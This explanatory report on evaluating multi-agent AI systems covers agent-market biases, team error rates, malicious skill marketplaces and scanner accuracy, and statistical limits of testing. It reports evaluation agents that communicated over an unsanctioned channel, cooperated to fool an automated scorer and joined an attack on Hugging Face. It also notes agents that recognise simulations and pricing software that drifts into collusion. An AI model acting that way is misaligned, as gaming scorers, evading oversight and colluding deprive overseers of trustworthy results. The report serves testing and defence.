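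When a perfect search gave agents in the market the three best matches, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. When agents had to search for themselves, more choice made the outcome worse. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

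Agents also chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in GPT-4.1's best case the advantage was only about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%).

A tester could find this habit by giving a single agent three offers. In a market, the habit also affects everyone else, because a business would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its service. Bansal and colleagues infer that a race for speed could follow, but their simulation couldn't produce one because its agents didn't learn from earlier trades. The simulation also used synthetic data and models from 2024 and 2025.

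A real market provides evidence about agents that do adapt to each other, though the software was simpler. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues (2020) of German petrol stations that adopted adaptive pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that amounted to collusion. Software that optimizes for profit can arrive at high prices by trial and error, without being programmed to collude.

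### When agents catch each other's mistakes

More agents also mean more chances for one to notice another's mistake. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when using more agents is worthwhile by comparing single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every team design did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

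Kim and colleagues also measured how errors multiplied in the records of the agents' work. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams that simply combined the outputs of separate agents, and by 4.4 in teams where a central coordinator checked the outputs first. Checking therefore removed much of the added error, but not all of it. A team can still score better than one agent, as in financial analysis, because an error along the way doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

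*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the same effect. Suppose n agents each make an error with probability p, a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, and the job fails if any error survives. The probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If ten agents each have a 5% error rate, the job fails 40% of the time without checking. If the coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the job fails 12% of the time. When error rates are small, catching about three quarters of the errors would also produce the ratio between 17.2 and 4.4. The comparison is loose because Kim and colleagues counted errors in the records rather than failed jobs.

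This model assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the coordinator is equally good at catching all of them. Neither assumption is likely to hold if the coordinator and the workers run on the same language model. Their errors may still be correlated if they run on different ones. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by a different Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement may be chance if the questions had only a few possible answers.

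The value of a second agent varied widely between the simulated workplaces. In the discount workplace, later steps caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer. If later steps caught the same share in the 100-step chain, its chance of success would rise from 37% to about 69%. But in the restricted-data workplace, the relay agent passed on 70 of the 73 improper disclosures it received. It may have had little reason to stop them, since the information was accurate and only the recipient was wrong.

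Ma and colleagues then repaired the workplaces and ran each one 20 more times. They attached the employee's permissions to the request for restricted data, and the data was no longer disclosed. They also required a separate check of the evidence before the incident report became official, and the report no longer placed false blame. Across all five workplaces, the original failure occurred in 3 of 100 runs.

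These repairs suggest that a check works better when it draws on something the first agent can't influence, such as a payment ledger or a list of permissions. Evidence that the repairs work is still limited. Ma and colleagues retested with one fixed setup, and a failure that occurs in 5% of runs would not appear in about 36% of 20-run batches. New audits also produced 30 findings beyond the failures the repairs targeted.

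### The system that ran was not the one on paper

All these studies assume that the assessor knows which agents can communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact with each other through a channel OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

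Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks but gave the others useful information. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

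The evaluation included no pairs of interacting agents, but the 1,200 agents in the system that ran could form 719,400 pairs. An assessment of one isolated agent might have been accurate for that agent without covering the risk of the whole system.

The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. Their data also left out some of the communication of the agents under study. The setting was unusual, because those agents were skilled at breaking into systems and had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. An office agent has less reason to look for hidden channels, but the firm's assessor may also be assuming that agents are isolated.

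### Could a group become generally capable first?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extends the idea of group capability to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable by itself. This is an argument about the future, not an experimental finding.

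The paper's argument starts from the uneven abilities of current agents, which may solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Agents also have different strengths because they use different tools and surrounding software, and firms have an economic reason to use cheap specialists for most tasks. If shared protocols let these agents find and pay each other, the network could cover more kinds of work than any single agent. In the paper's example, one agent gathers market news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third analyses the trend and a coordinator writes the report.

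Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a network of agents would become generally capable, since teams did much worse than single agents when the steps of a task depended on each other. A network that handles many separate tasks may still be poor at carrying out a long plan. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that high costs of connecting agents would delay the emergence of a generally capable network. Their argument also depends on timing, because single agents are improving quickly too, and one could become generally capable before any network does.

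The Hugging Face incident supports a weaker claim, that a group of agents can do things none of its members can. It doesn't show a patchwork of complementary specialists, because many of the agents were copies of a few models, all built for the same kind of task. Even so, the weaker claim affects how an assessor should read capability tests, because developers usually run them on individual agents, and a group could pass a dangerous threshold while every agent in it stays below.

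## How well do skill marketplaces vet what they list?

A marketplace can examine every skill before anyone installs it, whereas nobody can examine every agent that the accounts agent might meet. A good check would protect every firm that downloads from the marketplace. The best-documented marketplace is OpenClaw's ClawHub. Security companies found a large malicious campaign there in February 2026, and ClawHub has since added several layers of automated screening.

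### From open uploads to automated screening

In early February, anyone with a text file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to developers, reported that the registry had no security review. It also had no code signing, which lets users confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

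Some malicious skills belonged to a campaign that the security firm Koi named ClawHavoc. They posed as useful tools and stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Download counts and reviews gave users little protection, because attackers could inflate both. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) cites a report that one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone detected it.

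ClawHub responded by sending published skills to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. It also introduced its own automated review, ClawScan, and in June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector scanner assesses what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting process. VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a pattern-matching scanner each examine the skill. ClawScan then weighs their results with information about the publisher and uses a language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub would sign approved skills as a last step, but this is only a proposal. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are describing their own employers' products.

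ClawHub also displays five narrower judgements by a language model. These cover whether a skill's abilities match its purpose, whether its instructions stay within that purpose, how it installs, which passwords it requests and how much lasting access it requests. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected these judgements in June for skills used in software engineering. It found that 68% of the skills passed the installation check without comment, but only 23% passed the check on the scope of their instructions without comment.

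Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces don't require a security review. ClawHub now requires an automated review, but it doesn't require a person to read the skill.

### Six numbers for one problem

Published counts of bad skills range from 76 to 1,467, mostly because they cover different dates and samples and use different definitions. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest figure for the ClawHavoc campaign, 1,184.

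| Count | Sample | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | 2,857 ClawHub skills that Koi audited around the start of February | Malicious skills |
| 824 | Koi's later update, after the registry had grown | Malicious skills |
| 1,184 | The whole ClawHavoc campaign | Malicious skills attributed to the campaign |
| 76 | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, on 5 February | Malicious skills that people at Snyk confirmed |
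| 534 | The same 3,984 | Skills with at least one critical issue |
| 1,467 | The same 3,984 | Skills with at least one security flaw of any severity |

The first three figures are successive totals for a growing problem, so they don't contradict each other. Only the count of 341 has a matching sample, which gives a rate of 11.9%. Dividing 1,184 by the size of the registry in June would be misleading, because ClawHub had removed many of those skills and doubled in size by then.

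The 76 skills Snyk counted make up 1.9% of its sample, far below Koi's rate, although the two audits were close in time. Part of the gap may come from the second marketplace, and part from Snyk's requirement that a person confirm each case. Removals also mattered, since only eight of the 76 were still on ClawHub when Snyk published.

All these figures count uploads, not attackers. Snyk attributes more than 40 skills to a single account that seems to have generated them automatically, and it counts a copy under a new name as a new skill. One attacker who uploads many skills can therefore raise the percentage substantially without making the typical skill more dangerous.

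### Malicious, vulnerable or merely suspicious

A malicious skill is meant to cause harm, whereas a vulnerable one has a weakness that others could exploit. Snyk's 534 critical cases include both, because they cover exposed passwords as well as malware. Its figure of 1,467 is a count of flawed skills rather than malicious ones, and is the source of the 36.8% in Jiang and colleagues' survey of skills.

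The best-known academic survey has the same problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. Its definition of a vulnerability covers malicious code, careless code and potentially dangerous patterns that may be harmless, because the detector can't reliably tell these apart. For example, a script counts as vulnerable if it doesn't fix which version of another program it needs. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for finding weaknesses looks much like a tool for exploiting them.

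They also report that 5.2% of the skills contain high-severity patterns that "strongly" suggest malicious intent. But they base severity only on the type of pattern and don't separately assess what the skill's author intended.

Detection errors matter less here than the definition. When Liu and colleagues compared the detector with labels that people had assigned, 86.7% of its flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the corrected share is

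26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%,

which is almost the same as the published one. A narrower definition of "vulnerability" could change it far more. The survey also had to leave out 7,353 skills whose authors or hosts had already deleted them, and those may have been worse than the rest.

ClawHub's own labels separate the categories better. On 31 May 2026, ClawScan rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3%, or 206 skills, malicious. "Suspicious" means that a user should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label, which controls Roku television devices, is genuine and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it doesn't properly disclose that other channels can also send it commands. ClawScan rated about 124 skills suspicious for every one it rated malicious, so adding the two together gives an alarming total that mostly reflects poor documentation and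 broad permissions.

The fall from Koi's 12% to 0.3% could be because ClawHub removed the bad skills it knew about, or because the remaining ones are harder to detect. An automated label isn't enough to tell which.

### Why the scanners disagree

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on ClawHub's listings in June: VirusTotal, a pattern-matching scanner and one based on a language model. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of them. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446.

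Koc and colleagues found much the same in May. Of the skills that at least one of their three scanners flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. They argue that this is expected because the scanners examine different things.

| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files in the package, compared with known malware and web addresses of bad reputation | Instructions that give an agent too much authority |
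| Pattern matching | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources in text and code | Whether the command makes sense for the skill's purpose |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared abilities and the skill's description | Known malware, code outside its view and behaviour at run time |

The verdicts partly support this reading. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawScan called suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it called malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's own machine got SkillSpector's highest risk score and a clean verdict from ClawScan. Both seem right, because the skill uses sensitive access for its stated purpose. However, ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it gives a verdict, so its agreement with VirusTotal on malicious skills does not independently confirm that VirusTotal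 was correct.

How much scanners disagree also depends on the sample. Among the skills that VirusTotal or SkillSpector flagged in May, both flagged about 9%. In Cao and colleagues' June collection of software-engineering skills, the figure was about 41%. A single scanner's results can also vary. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found in March that VirusTotal failed 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. In Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May, it failed 8%. The mix of skills, the scanner's settings or the treatment of its labels could explain the drop.

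Low overlap alone can't show whether the scanners complement each other or are unreliable, so someone has to judge the skills separately. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience label 180 listings without seeing the scanners' results, then resolve their differences. Based on these labels, the language-model scanner had an estimated sensitivity of 61% (the share of listings deserving a flag that it flagged) and specificity of 81% (the share of other listings that it did not flag). The corresponding estimates were 22% and 95% for pattern matching, and 25% and 85% for VirusTotal.

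Even combined, the scanners would have missed skills that deserved a flag. Of the 276 listings in the pool that the sample represents, 154 got no flag from any scanner. Based on the labels, about 37 of those deserved one. A flag in this study meant that a person should look at the skill, not that it was malware. The pool was also small and unusual, because it contained only listings that exactly matched an archive from March.

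### What the surrounding project can explain

Many scanner warnings might disappear if scanners considered the project a skill belongs to. A skill that reads passwords is less alarming if it is part of a well-documented password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on skills from GitHub and marketplaces that link to it. They left out ClawHub, which stores its own copies of skills without the surrounding project. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, they asked a language model to compare each skill with its project's documentation and code. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. The comparison cost about one US cent per skill.

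The 0.52% includes only skills that matched their project, came from a project that looked suspicious, and weren't security tools. It leaves out malicious skills in otherwise respectable projects, so it isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The model also read only short extracts from each project, and an attacker can write reassuring documentation. Two researchers checked 18 flagged projects and judged them all harmless, but a sample of that size would quite often contain no harmful projects even if one in ten were harmful.

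The experiment gives good reason to think that scanners overstate the problem when they assess a skill in isolation. The accounts agent's owner can easily make a similar comparison by asking whether an invoice-matching skill needs what it requests.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 listings, 2% of them malicious, and its scanner has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The scanner flags 180 of the 200 malicious skills and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless ones, which is 490. Only 27% of the 670 flagged skills are malicious.

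The result depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. The table keeps the same scanner but varies that rate, using ClawScan's 0.3%, the example's 2% and a figure close to Koi's.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills | Flagged in total | Flags that are correct | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 526 | 5% | 3 |
| 2% | 200 | 670 | 27% | 20 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,520 | 71% | 120 |

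When a registry removes malicious skills, a larger share of its scanner's flags will therefore be false alarms, even though the scanner is as accurate as before. Reviewers may then start approving flagged skills without checking them properly.

In the 2% case, a pass from the scanner is more informative than a flag. Of the 9,330 skills that pass, 20 are malicious, so a pass lowers the chance that a given skill is malicious from 2% to about 0.2%. An owner who installs ten random skills has an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill without the scanner, and about a 2% chance if they install only skills that pass. This large improvement assumes that the 20 missed skills are no more popular than the others, but some attackers inflate download counts to make their skills more popular.

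A registry could block only skills that two such scanners both flag. If the scanners' errors were independent, this rule would block about 187 skills, 87% of them malicious, but miss 38 malicious ones. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would miss only two malicious skills but would also block about 956 harmless ones. No setting removes both kinds of error, so the registry has to choose between missing more malicious skills and blocking more harmless ones.

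The scanner in the example is probably better than the real ones. None of the three that Xiong and Zhang audited came near 90% sensitivity, although the audit's human reviewers were looking for something broader than malice. Snyk claims that its most serious checks detect 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills, with no false alarms among 100 popular skills. But its own scanning seems to have helped find the confirmed cases, which would inflate the detection rate. A scanner with no false alarms among 100 skills could also still flag nearly 3% of harmless skills, or about 290 in the example.

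The registry's size makes human review, the obvious remedy, difficult. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. At the example's rates, about 4,400 of the June listings would need a second look, which would take around 730 hours at ten minutes each. User feedback doesn't replace that review, since 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang also found that 85% of the skills they could read contained text suggesting at least one privileged ability, such as running commands or using a network.

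### Malicious skills that passed

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main screening tools. It found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Three delivered software that steals passwords and similar data, and two used agents to make money for the skills' creators. Another company had publicly disclosed one of the five in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

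Unit 42 found five malicious skills in a registry of tens of thousands but doesn't say how many it examined. The finding therefore shows that malicious skills got through, but not how often. The delay is more worrying than the count, because the skills no longer needed to be detected once someone had published the evidence.

Hossain and colleagues tried to measure how many malicious skills scanners miss, using a benchmark of confirmed malicious skills from OpenClaw's ecosystem. Simpler scanners missed up to 89% of them. Their own method adds a second stage, in which an agent uses the skill in an isolated environment while software records its actions. This can provide evidence that a suspicious skill is malicious, but the second stage only accepts skills that both the first stage and a marketplace scanner have flagged. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a skill that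 either of them missed.

### What better records would tell an assessor

Since scanning produces both false alarms and misses, some proposals focus on what a marketplace should know about its listings. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes a small finance team that installs an add-on that promises to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls about a forwarded confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which add-on ran, what access it had, what it changed, or whether disabling it stopped it. Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace that can't answer these questions from its own records isn't ready to distribute such software at scale.

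| Proposed duty | What an assessor would learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publishers | Who is answerable for a skill and what else they have published | Whether the skill is safe |
| Declared permissions | What the author says the skill needs | Whether the skill stays within those limits |
| Version tracking | Whether the installed skill is the one somebody tested | Whether content it fetches has changed |
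| Activity records | What ran, with which access, and what it changed | What the skill would do in other circumstances |
| Quick removal | How long a known threat stays available | How many installed copies survive |

ClawHub already names an owner for 99.8% of its listings, but the owner is only a GitHub account. A verified identity would make it easier to connect 40 uploads from one source. It would do less to catch honest mistakes, as the Roku skill illustrates. Someone else can also take over an identity. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two other marketplaces that pointed to abandoned GitHub projects whose names a stranger could have claimed. ClawHub avoids that risk by distributing its own copies.

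Declared permissions are currently the weakest of the five. The skill format lets authors list the tools a skill may use, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the agent's software to enforce the list. Anthropic's Claude Code does enforce it, but the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. An assessor who tested a skill in one could therefore draw a false conclusion about the other. Few skill authors seem to declare permissions at all. Xiong and Zhang's program found 153,986 signs of privileged abilities in ClawHub skills, only 450 of which came from formal declarations.

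Version tracking would help more with the accounts agent's changes between Monday and Friday. Li and colleagues observe that a user's approval is tied to a skill's name, not its content, so it carries over to later versions. With a record of the exact files, the assessor could see the change and know that earlier test results no longer apply. Only one of the four marketplaces that Cao and colleagues studied, ClawHub, supplied version information. But some skills take instructions from elsewhere each time they run, and those instructions can change while the version stays the same. Li and colleagues cite a survey that found references to untrusted outside instructions in 17,822 of 142,836 skills.

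Activity records are the only item on the list that shows what a skill did in a particular firm. They would also show some effects of skills used together, which a marketplace misses when it vets each listing separately. But they only become available after the skill has acted, and a complete log of the accounts agent would contain a lot of confidential information. Bouzoukas wants users to be able to read these records, but doesn't settle how much of them a marketplace should hold.

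Removal needs to reach installed copies as well as listings. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in July 2026 that accumulated more than 1.7 million installations. The platforms took down the listings within twelve hours of learning about them, but copies remained on users' machines and on other sites, and the skill format has no way to recall them. Bouzoukas proposes a switch that stops a skill from running, and wants marketplaces to publish how long they take to disable a skill. The owner of the accounts agent would learn more from that figure than from a "pass" badge about how long the firm might be exposed after somebody finds a problem.

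Outside assessors can use these records only while the marketplace provides them. While Xiong and Zhang were collecting data, ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible, and the registry stopped supplying the text of users' comments.

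## What can testing establish about a system whose behaviour is open-ended?

Before relying on a test of the accounts agent, the owner needs to know whether the results will still hold next month, on other tasks and with suppliers who weren't part of the test. Reid and colleagues treat this as a question of validity in their 2025 guide. An assessment is valid if strong evidence shows that it measures what the assessor intends to measure and that its results are a sound basis for the decision being made. A test can therefore be valid for one decision but not for another. If the agent matches a hundred invoices correctly, the owner has good evidence that it can match invoices, but almost none that it will keep the payroll private.

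### Five kinds of validity

Reid and colleagues divide validity into five types, largely following Salaudeen and colleagues (2025). For each type, the last column of the table gives an invented example of a weakness in a test of the accounts agent.

| Type | Question | A weakness in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Every test invoice is in English, but a fifth of the suppliers write in French |
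| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard or with real outcomes? | Nobody has compared test scores with errors in the firm's books |
| Construct | Does the measurement capture what it is supposed to stand for? | The tester counts refusals as caution, but the agent refuses because it can't open the file |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | The simulated suppliers always reply promptly and clearly |
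| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The owner stops reading outgoing mail because the test went well |

A test is rarely strong on all five, so Reid and colleagues advise assessors to combine several methods and see whether the results agree.

### Five methods and how they mislead

In a simulation, real agents act in a virtual environment, where software or another language model stands in for the rest of the world. Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing multi-agent systems before deployment. An agent's next step depends on everything that has happened so far, so a single question and answer reveals little about how a group will behave after twenty rounds. In a simulation, the tester can also change one condition at a time, such as the number of agents.

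Every simplification in a simulation can hide a failure. An agent that copes with three tools may choose badly among thirty, and a short run will miss behaviour that appears only once the agents have adapted to each other. More detail doesn't always help, because an elaborate simulation may resemble offices in general but be hard to adjust to a particular office. Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor to compensate. If the agent fails in 2% of simulated runs and the assessor chooses a factor of five, the estimated failure rate in real use is 10%. They offer no formula for the factor, which should be larger when the assessor has less confidence in the simulation.

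Observational data are records of what agents did, including their tool calls, messages, memory and written reasoning. These records can show where a failure began, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its output. An agent may write that it will check a recipient's address, then send the message without checking it. Logs also omit messages that an agent should have sent but didn't. The records are usually too long for people to read, so testers often have a second language model judge them. Reid and colleagues advise comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the judge or the system changes meaningfully.

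An error rate of 4% means little without a baseline. The tester might compare the group of agents with a single agent, a human team, the best possible result or the system's own past performance. A comparison is misleading if the two did different work. For example, a clerk who handles the invoices the agent couldn't match will make more mistakes than the agent, even if the clerk is better at the job. Comparing the system with its past performance can reveal a decline, but it doesn't show that the system was acceptable to begin with.

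Red teaming means deliberately creating conditions in which the system is likely to fail. The testers might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold information from one of them or add an agent that malfunctions. In 2026, Reid and colleagues also recommended corrupting the work that agents pass to each other, to see whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Red teaming can find failures that would take months to appear in ordinary use. But the testers chose the conditions, so the share of their runs that fail doesn't show how often the system will fail in normal work. If they find nothing, they may have lacked time, skill or a reason to look hard. To address the last of these, the 2025 guide recommends that red teams be independent of the developers or have incentives for genuine stress testing.

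A capability benchmark is a set of scored tasks that measures whether an agent can do something, such as write code or read a chart. A high score can reflect a narrower skill than the one the benchmark is named for. A test of code completion, for instance, may mostly measure the ability to fill in routine code. Reid and colleagues therefore advise assessors to choose the abilities that matter for the deployment, measure them, and then vary the conditions. To test the forecasting agent that misread 10,500 as 105,000, they would present numbers in several formats, such as "105,000" and "105.000,00", and record the error rate for each.

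### Lessons from a joint government exercise

Government AI institutes have tried some of these methods together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by their international network, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and no later one. The third concerned agents, and the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of the nine participants, which included Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and the United Kingdom. They aimed to learn how to test agents rather than to rank models.

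One strand of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average, and the smaller one about 23%. A fail didn't always mean harm, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused the task or couldn't carry it out. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. The overall pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, a problem of construct validity. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of scenario.

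They also compared two judge models with human annotators. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

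The testers noticed at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. In one, the agent created a fake identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. If the agent would have refused outside a simulation, the test overstated the danger. A test would understate the danger of an agent that behaves better when it recognises the test. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this awareness to the tools' design, and advise testers to copy the conventions of real services. Their simulated GitHub search tool, for example, didn't support the site's usual search syntax.

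The other strand tested two models on cybersecurity challenges, with ten attempts at each task. On a benchmark of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and the other did so for 39. The result of a single attempt would therefore have depended partly on chance for about half the benchmark. This is a reason for caution about the fraud and leakage results, which come from one run for each model and language.

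Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts may be enough to measure something an agent does fairly often. The failures that worry the owner of the accounts agent should be much rarer, and five attempts would almost certainly miss them.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a tester runs the accounts agent 300 times on varied tasks, and it never sends out a confidential file. If every run has the same probability p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

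(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

An agent with a failure rate above 1% would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For other numbers of clean runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit as the full formula. The next table shows how many failures each limit allows for a large service that runs 10,000 tasks a day and for a small firm that runs 40 tasks a day, five days a week.

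| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Large service | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 a day | 19 a week |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day | 2 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day | 1 every five weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day | 1 a year |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But 300 clean runs are weaker evidence than they appear. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would have a 74% chance of completing all 300 without a failure, and in the large service it would then fail about ten times a day. Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the type of failure. The small firm could tolerate two misfiled invoices a week, but not two payroll leaks.

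If the agent fails once in the 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the tester then repairs the fault and reruns the failed task successfully, it would be a mistake to report 300 successes, because 299 of them came from the agent before the repair and only one from the repaired agent.

The calculation also depends on how the tester chose the tasks. If the 300 runs were ten runs of each of 30 tasks, and failure depended entirely on the task, the repeats would add no information and the limit would be 9.5%. The mixed results in the cybersecurity exercise suggest that repeats usually add some information, but less than new tasks would.

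Random sampling can also miss rare kinds of task. Suppose one real task in 200 involves the payroll file. A random sample of 300 tasks would include an average of 1.5 payroll tasks, and 22% of such samples would include none. The tester would learn more by running 300 payroll tasks. If none of them leaked the file, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 1% for payroll tasks and 0.005% for all tasks together, provided that no other task could leak the file. That condition is hard to guarantee for an agent that chooses its own steps, since it might open the payroll file while looking for a supplier's address.

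The limit also depends on how many failures are detected. If a judge model catches only 70% of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs is about 1.4%. If the runs took place in a simulation, the assessor should apply the safety factor to the limit rather than to the observed rate, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. A factor of five raises a limit of 1% to 5%.

### What makes the limit lapse

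A limit from clean runs applies only to the agent that the tester ran. Reid and colleagues warn in the 2025 guide that after rewording the prompt or adding a tool, one is "effectively testing a different agent". Suppose the accounts agent gets a new tool after its 300 clean runs and uses it in 5% of its tasks. None of the runs included that tool, so they can't rule out a failure every time the agent uses it. Even if the agent handles its other tasks as before, the limit rises from 1% to 6%. The new tool could also change how the agent approaches those other tasks, in which case the old runs support no limit at all.

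A model update affects every task. The new model may well be safer, but the 300 runs tested the old one. If the agent's model, tools or skills changed five times a week, restoring the 1% limit each time would take 1,500 runs, while the agent does only 200 real tasks in that time. The owner could instead repeat 30 tasks after each change. That would reveal a serious deterioration, but an agent that had started to fail in 2% of its tasks would pass more than half the time.

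An adaptive attacker makes the calculation invalid even if the agent stays the same, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one wording in a thousand would make the agent email the payroll to a stranger. A tester who tried 300 random wordings would probably find none that worked. An attacker who tried a thousand would have a 63% chance of finding one, and could then reuse it, bringing the failure rate for that attacker's emails close to 100%. In Wu and colleagues' search for dangerous tool chains, altered inputs succeeded far more often than the originals, so a test with a fixed list of attacks can greatly understate the danger.

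Testers can imitate an adaptive attacker by revising their attacks after each failure, as Wu and colleagues did. The result then depends on how much effort the testers put in, so a report that the agent resisted attack is hard to interpret unless it states how many attempts they made and what they knew about the defences.

### Testing one agent and testing the group

Even a reliable limit for every agent would not give a limit for the group. Reid and colleagues (2026) call this the "agent-system evaluation gap". Failures that arise from interaction often need time to emerge and spread, so a tester has to assemble all the agents as they will run in practice, with shared files and message channels, and let them interact for many rounds. This takes a lot of computation. If ten agents each act once a round for 50 rounds, 300 runs require 150,000 actions, and those runs would still cover only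 a small share of what the group could do.

Even deciding which agents to include in a test can be hard, because agents and links may change during deployment, and the agents may change their behaviour as they adapt to each other. The accounts agent also deals with the tax service's agent. The owner can't copy that agent into a test environment or inspect its design or settings, and each company keeps its own logs. The two companies could agree to a joint test, but the firm can't arrange one with an unknown agent on the open web.

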